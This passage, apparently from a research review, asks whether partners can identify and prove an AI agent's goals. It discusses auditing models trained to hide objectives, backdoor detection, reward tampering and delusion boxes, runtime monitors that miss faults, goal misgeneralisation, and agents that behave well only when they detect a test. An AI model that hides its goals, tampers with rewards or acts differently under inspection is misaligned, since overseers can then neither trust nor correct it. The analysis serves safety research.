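In both of these studies, the researchers knew in advance what the agent was supposed to do. A partner may have to find a goal that the agent conceals and nobody has disclosed. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues created such a case to test whether auditors could find the hidden goal. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish, and another was that they penalise a certain feature in code written in the language Kotlin. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to hide these biases.

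Ascribing to the model the objective of pleasing reward models connects its odd recipes and odd code, which otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett required a goal to unify behaviour in this way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the hidden objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as steering users towards emotional attachment or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which got the model to continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58 per cent.

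Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. On average, five of these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. In a model whose hidden habit was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems, one tool detected ideas about the format of programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the habit.

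These scores also depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One tool they used was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. It led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time for models trained directly, but only 16.3 per cent for models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

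In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found a correlation of 0.76 between how well a model had kept its general knowledge and how easily one tool could read its quirk. A tool's score may therefore partly depend on how much training damaged the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

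Szablewski and colleagues also found that the best results usually require another model for comparison, such as the same model before it acquired the quirk. *Diff Mining* looks for words that the altered model favours more than the original does, and it found words connected with at least a third of the 52 biases in a replication of Marks and colleagues' model. A partner that has only the finished weights can't make this comparison.

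Auditors also find goals that aren't there, so an honest agent could lose a deal over a goal it doesn't have. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read a model's answers and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the model was an ordinary Llama with no planted quirk, the auditor reached the right conclusion in 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model's instructions. The auditor did worst when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, and then it typically described a non-existent goal of maximising user engagement.

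Some researchers have tried reading the weights without running the model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models inspected the weights of small language models as plain text, looking for one poisoned by malicious training. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 23 of 28 attempts at the easiest version of the task. In a harder version, the stronger model Astra mostly focused on the wrong weights and concluded that the poisoned model had learned to stop early.

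### From an explanation to a proof

Even the Sokoban experiments fall well short of a proof. A probe can show that information is present but not that it is used, since the planner with saved moves also has information that it never uses. Interventions can show use, but only in the cases tested. Bush and colleagues tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. A level with 40 open squares has about 3.3 million arrangements of the player and four boxes. A computer could check all of those, but there are far too many possible wall layouts to check. The interventions on boxes also failed in about a fifth of trials, so the explanation must be incomplete.

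Showing that a network has no other goals is harder still, because a probe detects only what somebody trained it to detect. We can rule out other goals in the planner by reading all of its code, but for a network we would need an account of everything that could affect its actions. That includes tendencies that no single part represents, such as the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early.

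A good causal explanation could nevertheless become the basis of a proof. Suppose researchers wrote a short program for the search they believe the Sokoban network performs, and a map from the network's activations to the program's variables. They would have to prove that, for every level, each step of the network matches a step of the program and leads to the same move. Biehl and Virgo's first condition has this form, with Bayes' rule in place of the program. If the match were only approximate, the researchers would have to prove that the errors were too small to change a move. A partner could then read the goal from the short program, as it can from the planner. Bush and colleagues provide candidates for the map and the program, since the network seems to search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. But their evidence for this search comes largely from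 inspecting examples.

The map could also do the planning itself. When the table is about to look up its move for B, a map could take the current room, compute the totals 8.1, 9 and 10, and attribute them to the table. The table would then appear to match the planner at every step, but only because the map contains a planner. Experimenters face the same problem with powerful probes. Bush and colleagues used probes with only 160 adjustable numbers, and Arghal and colleagues checked that larger probes didn't consistently predict plans better. The partners would have to agree on a limit to the map's computation before anyone started the proof, because whether a network contains a goal could depend on that limit.

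## Does a goal stated in the agent's terms say anything about the world?

Even after the partners agree how to read a network as a short program, the goal they find is stated in the program's own terms. In the planner, the goal is a 1 stored beside the symbol "C". Suppose the planner's sensor reads a letter painted on the wall of each room and stores it in a variable called *room*. If someone swaps the letters in A and C, an agent that starts in A will read "C" and stay in A forever.

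The earlier proofs about the planner's code still hold, because the code gives a reward of 1 for each step on which *room* equals "C". But nothing in the code ties the letter to one end of the building. We could say that the agent wants to be in room C and is wrong about where it is because of the paint, or that it wants to see the letter C and has succeeded. The code is the same either way, so a proof that the planner maximises this reward isn't a proof that it is trying to be in room C.

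### Readings, models and rooms

An agent's goal could concern its sensor readings, the states of its world model, or the world itself. The difference matters most when the agent can interfere with its own sensors. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", which *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes as a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them.

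In the three rooms, the box could be a switch in A that makes the sensor return "C" from then on, wherever the agent is. The planner's model has a single variable for both the letter it reads and the room it is in, so the model would represent the switch as a shortcut from A to C. The planner calculates a total of 10 for flipping the switch and 9 for heading right, so it flips the switch and stays in A.

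Ring and Orseau argue that agents which maximise a reward signal will generally use the box too. Suppose the largest possible reward per step is 1, the agent gives probability P to there being a box, and it could earn an average reward of r without using the box in a world that has one. An agent that decides to use the box can expect at least P per step, and one that decides not to can expect at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 1/2, this threshold is 2/3, and an agent that explores can become much more confident than that that the box exists. Hibbard notes that the argument is not a complete proof.

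Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model instead of its observations. He gives the example of his own dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about their wellbeing, he avoids anything that would mislead him about it. A planner built this way would have one variable for the letter and another for the room, and its model would predict that the switch changes only the letter. If the 1 is assigned to the room, flipping the switch before walking to C gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while walking straight there gives 9, so the agent does not flip the switch.

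This stops the agent from fooling itself, but something still has to make the second variable represent the room. When programmers write the model by hand, as they can for chess, they can attach the goal to it directly. If the agent learns its model, nobody knows in advance what the variables will be. Hibbard suggests that designers describe what they care about and let the agent look for a matching structure in its learned model. To specify a person, they might supply a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs. He accepts that the agent may find no match. It could also find the wrong one, such as the person's twin. A partner could perhaps prove that the agent serves whatever structure fits the description, but that proof would not establish who the structure represents.

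Even a full description of the agent and its surroundings may not settle whether it is cheating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. Two tiles set the reward for each rock and each diamond at +1 or −1, and the agent can switch a tile by stepping on it. The designers want only diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both tiles to +1 and push everything into the goal area.

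If the tiles are the agent's reward function, the agent has tampered with its own goal. But if they are order boards on which a customer shows what it will pay for, and the agent is allowed to change the order, then the agent is doing its job, even though the grid, the moves and the rewards are the same. As the paper acknowledges, nobody can identify tampering from the decision problem alone, because whether the agent has tampered depends on which part of its surroundings we interpret as the reward function and on what the designers intended.

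A proof about code can cover sensor readings, which are inputs to the program, and model states, which are values of its variables. Rooms are neither, so a proof about them needs extra premises, such as "the sensor returns 'C' if and only if the agent is in room C", and similar ones for A and B. If these premises hold and the wiring is sound, the planner provably reaches room C within two steps. After the redecoration the premises are false, so the agent can fail to reach room C even though the proof contains no mistake.

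### When the agent replaces its model

An agent may also decide that its model was wrong and adopt a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model whose basic objects don't include atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. The set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world is its ontology, so this problem is called an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis.

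A goal about sensor readings would avoid the problem, since the readings stay the same when the model changes. But de Blanc points out that designers care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and a reading is only a proxy for that. He instead looks for a way to translate the old utility function U, which gives the utility of each state in the old model. He constructs a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The map can also spread a new state over several old ones, giving each a probability. The new state's utility is then the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities.

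To choose φ, de Blanc requires that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate back with a second map, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should work in the opposite direction, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. He quantifies each disagreement with a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, adds them up, and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

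De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best maps found in ten runs match each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. They map the middle square about equally to the old second and third squares. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, the result de Blanc finds most plausible. He allows that someone might, at a stretch, prefer the square one step from the right end, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

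This case is easy because the sensor gives the right end its own reading in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square of four, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. Standing in the middle would then half satisfy the agent, although its original goal could only be met or not met. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models.

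The planner could face a similar choice. Suppose it learns that a wall with a door divides C into a near half and a far half, so the row is really A, B, near C, far C. Each half has a letter C on its wall. The old rewards were (0, 0, 1), and at least three ways of translating them to the new row seem defensible.

| New rewards | Reason | Where the agent goes from B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | The sensor returns "C" in both halves | into C, with no preference between the halves |
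| (0, 0, 1, 0) | The agent always came in from B and stopped, so it has only ever been in the near half | to the near half |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | C was the end of the row | to the far half |

If the rewards had measured an amount, such as the value of the goods the agent guards in each room, it might be right to divide C's reward between the halves. Dividing it can change the agent's choice even between the rooms it already knew. With the old rewards of (0, 0.8, 1), the agent preferred C to B. It still prefers C if each half keeps the full reward, but it stays in B if each half gets 0.5.

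If the planner's code contains a rule for translating its rewards, a partner can prove which row of the grid the agent will adopt. The partner can't prove that the agent had this goal all along, because the old goal didn't distinguish between the two halves of C. A program with no such rule might look up "near C" and "far C", find no entry for either and treat both as 0. All its rewards would then be 0, and it would no longer prefer any room to any other.

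### Translating between two partners

A partner that reads another agent's code has to work out what the variables refer to. The warehouse agent might prove that it maximises a variable called x₁₇. Unless the lorry agent can relate x₁₇ to something in its own model, it has a valid proof but doesn't know what the proof is about. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two models can make all the same predictions while having completely different internal structures, so x₁₇ may have no counterpart in the lorry agent's model.

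Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that a counterpart exists. Their theorem concerns latent variables, which a model uses to explain its observations but which nobody observes directly. Take a cold store with a thermometer at each end, each of which keeps a log. The warehouse agent explains the two logs with one latent variable, and the lorry agent explains them with another. The theorem assumes that:

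- the agents agree on how to divide the observations into two parts, here the north log and the south log;
- they give the same probabilities to every combination of the two logs;
- in each agent's model, the logs are independent of each other once the value of that agent's latent is known, so the latent explains everything the logs have in common. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

Under these assumptions, the warehouse agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of the lorry agent's, whatever latent the lorry agent uses, if and only if either log alone is enough to work out the warehouse agent's latent. This last condition is called redundancy, and a latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. With this guarantee, the lorry agent could in principle compute the variable in the warehouse agent's goal from its own model, which is what the partners need.

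Suppose the conditions hold exactly, and either log alone is enough to work out the warehouse agent's latent. Once we fix the lorry agent's latent, the logs are independent, so the value we work out from the north log is independent of the value we work out from the south log. But these two values are always equal, and two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies. So fixing the lorry agent's latent also fixes the warehouse agent's.

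Redundancy is also necessary. The lorry agent could use the north log itself as its latent, which satisfies mediation because the south log adds no information about the north log once the north log is known. So if the warehouse agent's latent is a function of whatever latent the lorry agent uses, it must be a function of the north log. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of the south log.

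Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a gas in equilibrium, where any sizeable chunk is enough to determine the temperature of the whole, and distant chunks have little else in common. A goal about the lamp in C fails completely, because no sensor detects the lamp and so no observation determines whether it is on. The lorry agent's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the lamp.

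The theorem allows for error, which matters because real measurements rarely determine anything exactly. If mediation is exact and each part of the observations leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the warehouse agent's latent, then the lorry agent's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.) In Wentworth and Lorell's example, somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 tosses leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12.

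The bound is much less useful with poor data. Suppose each thermometer shows only "warm" or "cold" and is right 90 per cent of the time. If the store is equally likely to be warm or cold, one reading leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees at most 0.94 bits, compared with 1 bit for somebody with no information. The partners could improve this by logging many readings at each end, if the errors are independent.

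Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each of the two parts of the observations reveals the same quantity on its own, and the parts are independent once we fix that quantity. Many things a business cares about, such as whether a customer is satisfied, probably don't meet this condition even approximately. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents that want to communicate should look for natural latents and use words for them. An agent that wants a partner to understand its goal could try to state the goal in those terms, but that may leave out part of what it wants.

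The theorem also proves that a translation exists but does not provide one. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. Because the theorem allows the lorry agent's latent to be a whole log of raw data, the function connecting it with x₁₇ could be too complicated for anyone to find. However, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that researchers can merge separately trained neural networks, both of which suggest that different minds often arrive at similar concepts.

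The result also applies to de Blanc's problem, with an agent's old and new models in place of the two partners. If the old variable was a natural latent and the new model makes the same predictions about the relevant observations, the new model determines the old variable. For the divided room, this supports (0, 0, 1, 1), which rewards the agent wherever *room* would have been "C". But it won't persuade someone who thinks the agent was trying to reach the end of the row, because that person denies that the goal was about this variable.

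### The specification and the building

Two partners can translate each other's terms perfectly and still both be wrong about the world, for instance if somebody has warmed the store and rigged both thermometers to hide it. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the program correct would not have prevented the error. Such a proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, but people write both using the same model of the world, and this model left out the moon. Smith would rather call the result "relative consistency" than correctness. Engineers can prove that a program will raise the voltage on a certain line by 3 volts, but this doesn't prove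 that it will launch a missile only if an attack is real, which is what they want.

The same gap appears in much simpler programs. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses leftpad, a function that adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given length. Programmers have proven that their versions return the right number of characters. But users want columns that line up on the screen, and text of the right length can still be misaligned because in many fonts five capital Ms are much wider than five vertical bars.

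In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) finds substantial gaps between the properties people care about and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. He objects to the proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) to verify AI systems against a safety specification and a world model. He says that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world.

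I think this is right, but moving the problem can still be useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, concedes that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. An explicit model lets people inspect and test those assumptions. The planner's premise about the sensor has three cases, which the partner can check by visiting three rooms. The check must take place in the actual building because, as Smith points out, a simulation tests a program against another model.

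The post adds that a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the partners were unsure whether the planner's wheels always work, they might assume only that each command to move either works or leaves the agent where it is. Weaker assumptions like this one are less likely to be false. The partners could no longer prove that the agent reaches C within two steps, but they could still prove that it never moves further from C if the sensor is right.

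This reply works best when people have written the model themselves. It helps less with a network that has learned its own variables, because the partners then need an explicit account of both the building and what those variables represent. The post is also about containing a powerful system, which is a more modest task than proving its goals, and it says that it isn't concerned with guiding the system's goals or intentions.

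Its other safeguard is a runtime monitor, a program that compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious system if they differ. In the redecorated building, the monitor detects the fault if the agent starts in B or C. From B, the agent goes right, expecting to read "C", and reads "A". From C, it reads "A", tries to go right, and reads "A" again instead of the predicted "B". But if the agent starts in A, it reads "C", stays where it is, and keeps reading "C", as predicted, so the monitor detects nothing. Somebody can discover that the agent is in the wrong room only by going there and recognising the room by something other than the letter on the wall.

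## Does a goal shown in some situations hold in all of them?

A claim about an agent's goal covers situations that nobody has tried as well as those already observed. Before somebody swapped the letters, the planner had gone to C on every run, and a partner with a long record of those runs would have felt sure that its goal was to be in C. But in the repainted building, an agent that starts in A stays there.

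The agent may have wanted to see the letter C all along, or it may want to be in room C but be wrong about where it is. It may also have the right goal and correct beliefs but fail to work out what to do, as it might in a building with a million rooms. Better sensors can correct a false belief, and a faster computer may make up for a lack of ability, but neither changes what the agent wants.

A lack of ability is sometimes easy to recognise. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model that chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated a grid, which leaves the route equally hard. This fits a model that is heading for the goal square but can't always find the best move on harder grids. It is harder to tell whether an agent has a different goal or a different belief.

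### One goal and two sets of beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what watching everything an agent does in one environment tells an observer about its actions in another. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, expressed as a utility function, that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and that its world model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment.

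In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called the tablet and the injection. Its goal is for patients to recover. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a second drug, which makes their blood pressure healthy. The last two columns give two world models the AI might have.

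| Type | Blood pressure without the second drug | What works without it | What works with it, on model 1 | What works with it, on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | injection | injection | injection |
| 2 | unhealthy | injection | neither | tablet |
| 3 | unhealthy | tablet | injection | tablet |
| 4 | healthy | both | both | both |
| 5 | unhealthy | neither | injection | tablet |

Without the second drug, the injection works for 60 per cent of patients and the tablet for 40 per cent. Both models predict this, so an AI with either model gives the injection. With the second drug, model 1 predicts success rates of 80 per cent for the injection and 20 per cent for the tablet, while model 2 predicts 40 per cent for the injection and 80 per cent for the tablet. An AI with model 1 will keep giving the injection and an AI with model 2 will switch to the tablet, although both have the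 same goal and behaved identically before.

The models can differ because the old data cover only two of the five types, the ones whose blood pressure was healthy anyway. To be certain that the AI won't choose the tablet, we have to show that the injection would do better even if it failed for everyone else and the tablet worked for everyone else. When recovery is all or nothing and the AI knows nothing more about the patient, Bellot and colleagues' condition for ruling out an action d* comes down to finding another action d for which

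P_d(z, success) + P_d*(z, failure) > 1.

Here z is healthy blood pressure, and P_d(z, success) is the proportion of patients in the old data who received d, had healthy blood pressure and recovered. To check whether we can rule out the tablet, we add the proportion who had healthy blood pressure and recovered with the injection (0.4) to the proportion who had healthy blood pressure and didn't recover with the tablet (0.2). The sum is 0.6, so we can't rule out the tablet. For the injection the sum is only 0.2.

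If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the sum is at most twice the proportion of patients who already had healthy blood pressure. Observers can therefore make a prediction only if more than half of the old patients had healthy blood pressure, as the new ones do. If 90 per cent of the old patients had it, and among them the injection always worked and the tablet worked half the time, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and observers could be sure the AI wouldn't choose the tablet.

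This condition is exact because, whenever no alternative meets it, d* is the best choice under some world model consistent with the data. Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of data from the old environment can rule out any action.

All this assumes that the observer knows the utility function. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own notion of health. They measure how strongly it favours the injection by subtracting the tablet's chance of success, as the AI sees it, from the injection's. If we know its goal, the lowest value that fits the data is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If we know only that the AI regards at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as healthy, they can guarantee only that the value is at least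 −0.64. If we know nothing about how its notion of health relates to recovery, that lower bound drops to −1, the same as with no data.

We can learn even less about some intentions from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own world model, its decisions would have worked out equally well had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that no behaviour can rule out this intention or show that an AI is even close to having it.

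These limits apply to learning from behaviour alone. Richens and colleagues could recover a world model from behaviour because their agents accept many goals, which the observer can set. An agent with one fixed goal reveals much less about its beliefs. A partner that can read the planner's code doesn't have this problem, because the code contains both the world model and the rewards.

### Agents that learned a different goal

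Researchers have trained agents that fail in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent received a reward only for reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

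The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels, but the intended goal had not. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same rewards throughout training, just as reaching C and reaching the end of the row did in the first engineer's trials.

They found similar results in other games. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They rewarded another agent for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

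The agent went for the coin much more often in the new levels when the coin had been placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, pursued the coin correctly. But all three remedies relied on somebody realising that the coin's position could vary, and they don't show what the agent would do if the coin changed colour.

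To separate goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent was pursuing some reward rather than following a fixed rule with no goal, given the path it took. In a small grid, this probability was over 0.99 for an agent that kept going to the goal's old position. It was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

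This method doesn't separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief. An agent that wanted coins but couldn't recognise one away from the end wall would also run past it. Langosco and colleagues say both that the agent might not recognise the coin in a new position and that it has learned to move right. The difference may not matter in CoinRun, but it would matter to a partner that planned to give the agent a better camera, which could help it recognise coins but wouldn't correct a wrong goal.

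### Preferences that depend on the task

One might expect a large language model to have more settled goals than a simple CoinRun agent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, allowing for some randomness in the choices.

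The larger models were more consistent. In the largest, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems, some of them alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

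Mazeika and colleagues found that rephrasing the questions or adding irrelevant text made little difference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues instead changed the task the model was doing when it had to choose. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. They made 20 choices for each pair in each setting.

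The overall order of outcomes barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives generally ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. But on average 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

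In a related experiment about countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effects of changing the task and changing the wording. One model's choices changed significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons between tasks and 10 per cent of comparisons between paraphrases. However, *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a study of moral preferences, found that using several versions of a question exposed inconsistencies that a single version would miss.

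Each setting can therefore have its own coherent utility function, and a model tested in only one setting will appear consistent. Someone making a deal with the model could probably rely on the broad order of its preferences, since a model that ranks nuclear war last in one setting is likely to do so in others. But the terms of a deal depend on how much of one thing the model would trade for another, which is much less stable across settings.

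Trhlik and colleagues say they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its idea of what the user expected. The medical AI example has the same problem. Here, a single goal of pleasing the reader could produce different choices for a teacher and for Reddit.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for inconsistency without changing the setting. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, giving 3,000 series of seven comparisons. In 41.3 per cent of these series, GPT-5.4 chose each version at least as often as the less desirable ones. This rose to 58.6 per cent when it could reason first.

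The test is strict because, with 20 trials for each comparison, a single choice in the wrong direction can make a whole series fail. Some of the failures may therefore be small. But the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 74.3 per cent with reasoning, which casts doubt on Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale.

Even a consistent ranking might not be a goal, because a goal should also affect what an agent does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of the models' other choices. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the work done for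 outcomes the model ranked high and low.

The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because when the prompt urged them to try hard, their work won 76.8 per cent of the time against work done without the urging. They weren't ignoring the sponsor altogether, because when it offered to fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work done with no sponsor. But they may not have fully believed in the sponsor.

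On the dispositional account, this is evidence that the fitted utilities are not goals, at least in writing tasks. The models choose as if they cared about these outcomes but don't work harder to bring them about. A partner that inferred an agent's goals from a questionnaire could be wrong about what the agent will work to achieve.

### Agents that recognise a test

Tests support a claim about other situations only if the agent treats those situations the same way it treats the tests. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, because the software would have turned the controls fully on each time.

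We could build a planner that stores two lists of rewards and uses (0, 0, 1) when it detects an inspector's badge in the building and (1, 0, 0) otherwise. It would go to C during every inspection and to A on all other days. Even after 3,000 inspections without a violation, the partner would have learned nothing about ordinary days, because a statistical guarantee assumes that the test runs are a random sample of all runs.

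Tests can mislead even when an agent isn't deceptive. Trhlik and colleagues found that asking a bare question with no task, the usual method in earlier studies, gave the second most divergent rankings of the five settings, after the Reddit post. People seldom ask a language model to choose between pairs of abstract outcomes, so a model may behave differently in such a test simply because the task is unusual.

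Hiding the signs of a test helps only if the testers know what the signs are. The partner could instead look for the second list of rewards, which would be easy to find in the planner's code. But cryptographers have proven, under standard assumptions, that some hidden behaviours in neural networks can't feasibly be detected even with full access to the weights. So if a network's maker had reason to hide something, a failed search is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

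### What has the goal?

Whether a goal persists also depends on which system we attribute it to. If a programmer moves the planner's rewards into a separate file, which the program reads before every move, the program alone no longer has the goal of being in C. We can prove that it chooses the actions with the highest total reward, whatever rewards the file contains.

Richens and colleagues' agents work like this program. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that receives an instruction to repair a machine or find an engineer. The robot's weights enable it to do either, but its goal comes from the instruction.

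A language model's prompt plays a similar role, but the weights matter too. Arghal and colleagues' model went after useless keys, though its prompt gave it no reason to. Trhlik and colleagues' prompts named a kind of writing without mentioning values, but still changed the models' choices, and different models responded differently. So it makes more sense to ascribe a goal to the weights together with a prompt than to the weights alone.

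Many AI agents can also write to a memory, which can change their goals without changing their weights. Suppose the planner's file starts as (0, 0.5, 1), and the planner subtracts 0.2 from a room's reward whenever it finds the room too warm. If C is too warm three times, its reward falls to 0.4, below B's 0.5, so the planner moves to B and stays there as long as B is cool enough. An earlier proof that the planner stays in C is still valid for the original file, but it no longer applies to the planner. A proof that still applied after the file changed would have to cover the rule for changing it and make assumptions about the temperature.

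Tools add further premises to the proof. If the planner can fetch web pages and save what it finds, anyone who can edit those pages may be able to affect its rewards. The partner would have to prove that nothing from outside can reach the file, or include those people in its assumptions.

More training changes the model's weights. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to have the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that the change reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios. A proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones, so a developer that retrains its agent every month would need a new proof each time, or one proof that its training method always preserves the goal.

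A goal can also belong to only one part of an agent. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it, although an agent pursuing those high values would have stopped there. The critic resembles a table of rewards more closely than the actor does, but inferring the agent's goal from it would have led to the wrong prediction.

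A partner usually deals with the whole system, including its prompt, memory and tools, so the partner needs to know the whole system's goal. But a proof that covers more of the system needs more assumptions, and people will more often change something it depends on.

### Conditional goals

An agent can change its behaviour and still have a stable goal. Someone who cycles to work on dry days and takes the bus when it rains has the same goal either way. Similarly, a language model that makes different choices in a school essay and a video script may have the single goal of writing what its reader expects. We could then try to prove the whole conditional goal, including the agent's aim in each setting.

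This reply is right about many cases, but it makes stability too easy to achieve. The planner with two lists of rewards has a stable conditional goal, which is to be in C during inspections and in A at other times. If we allow any condition, we can describe every change of behaviour this way, so the claim that an agent has a stable goal rules nothing out.

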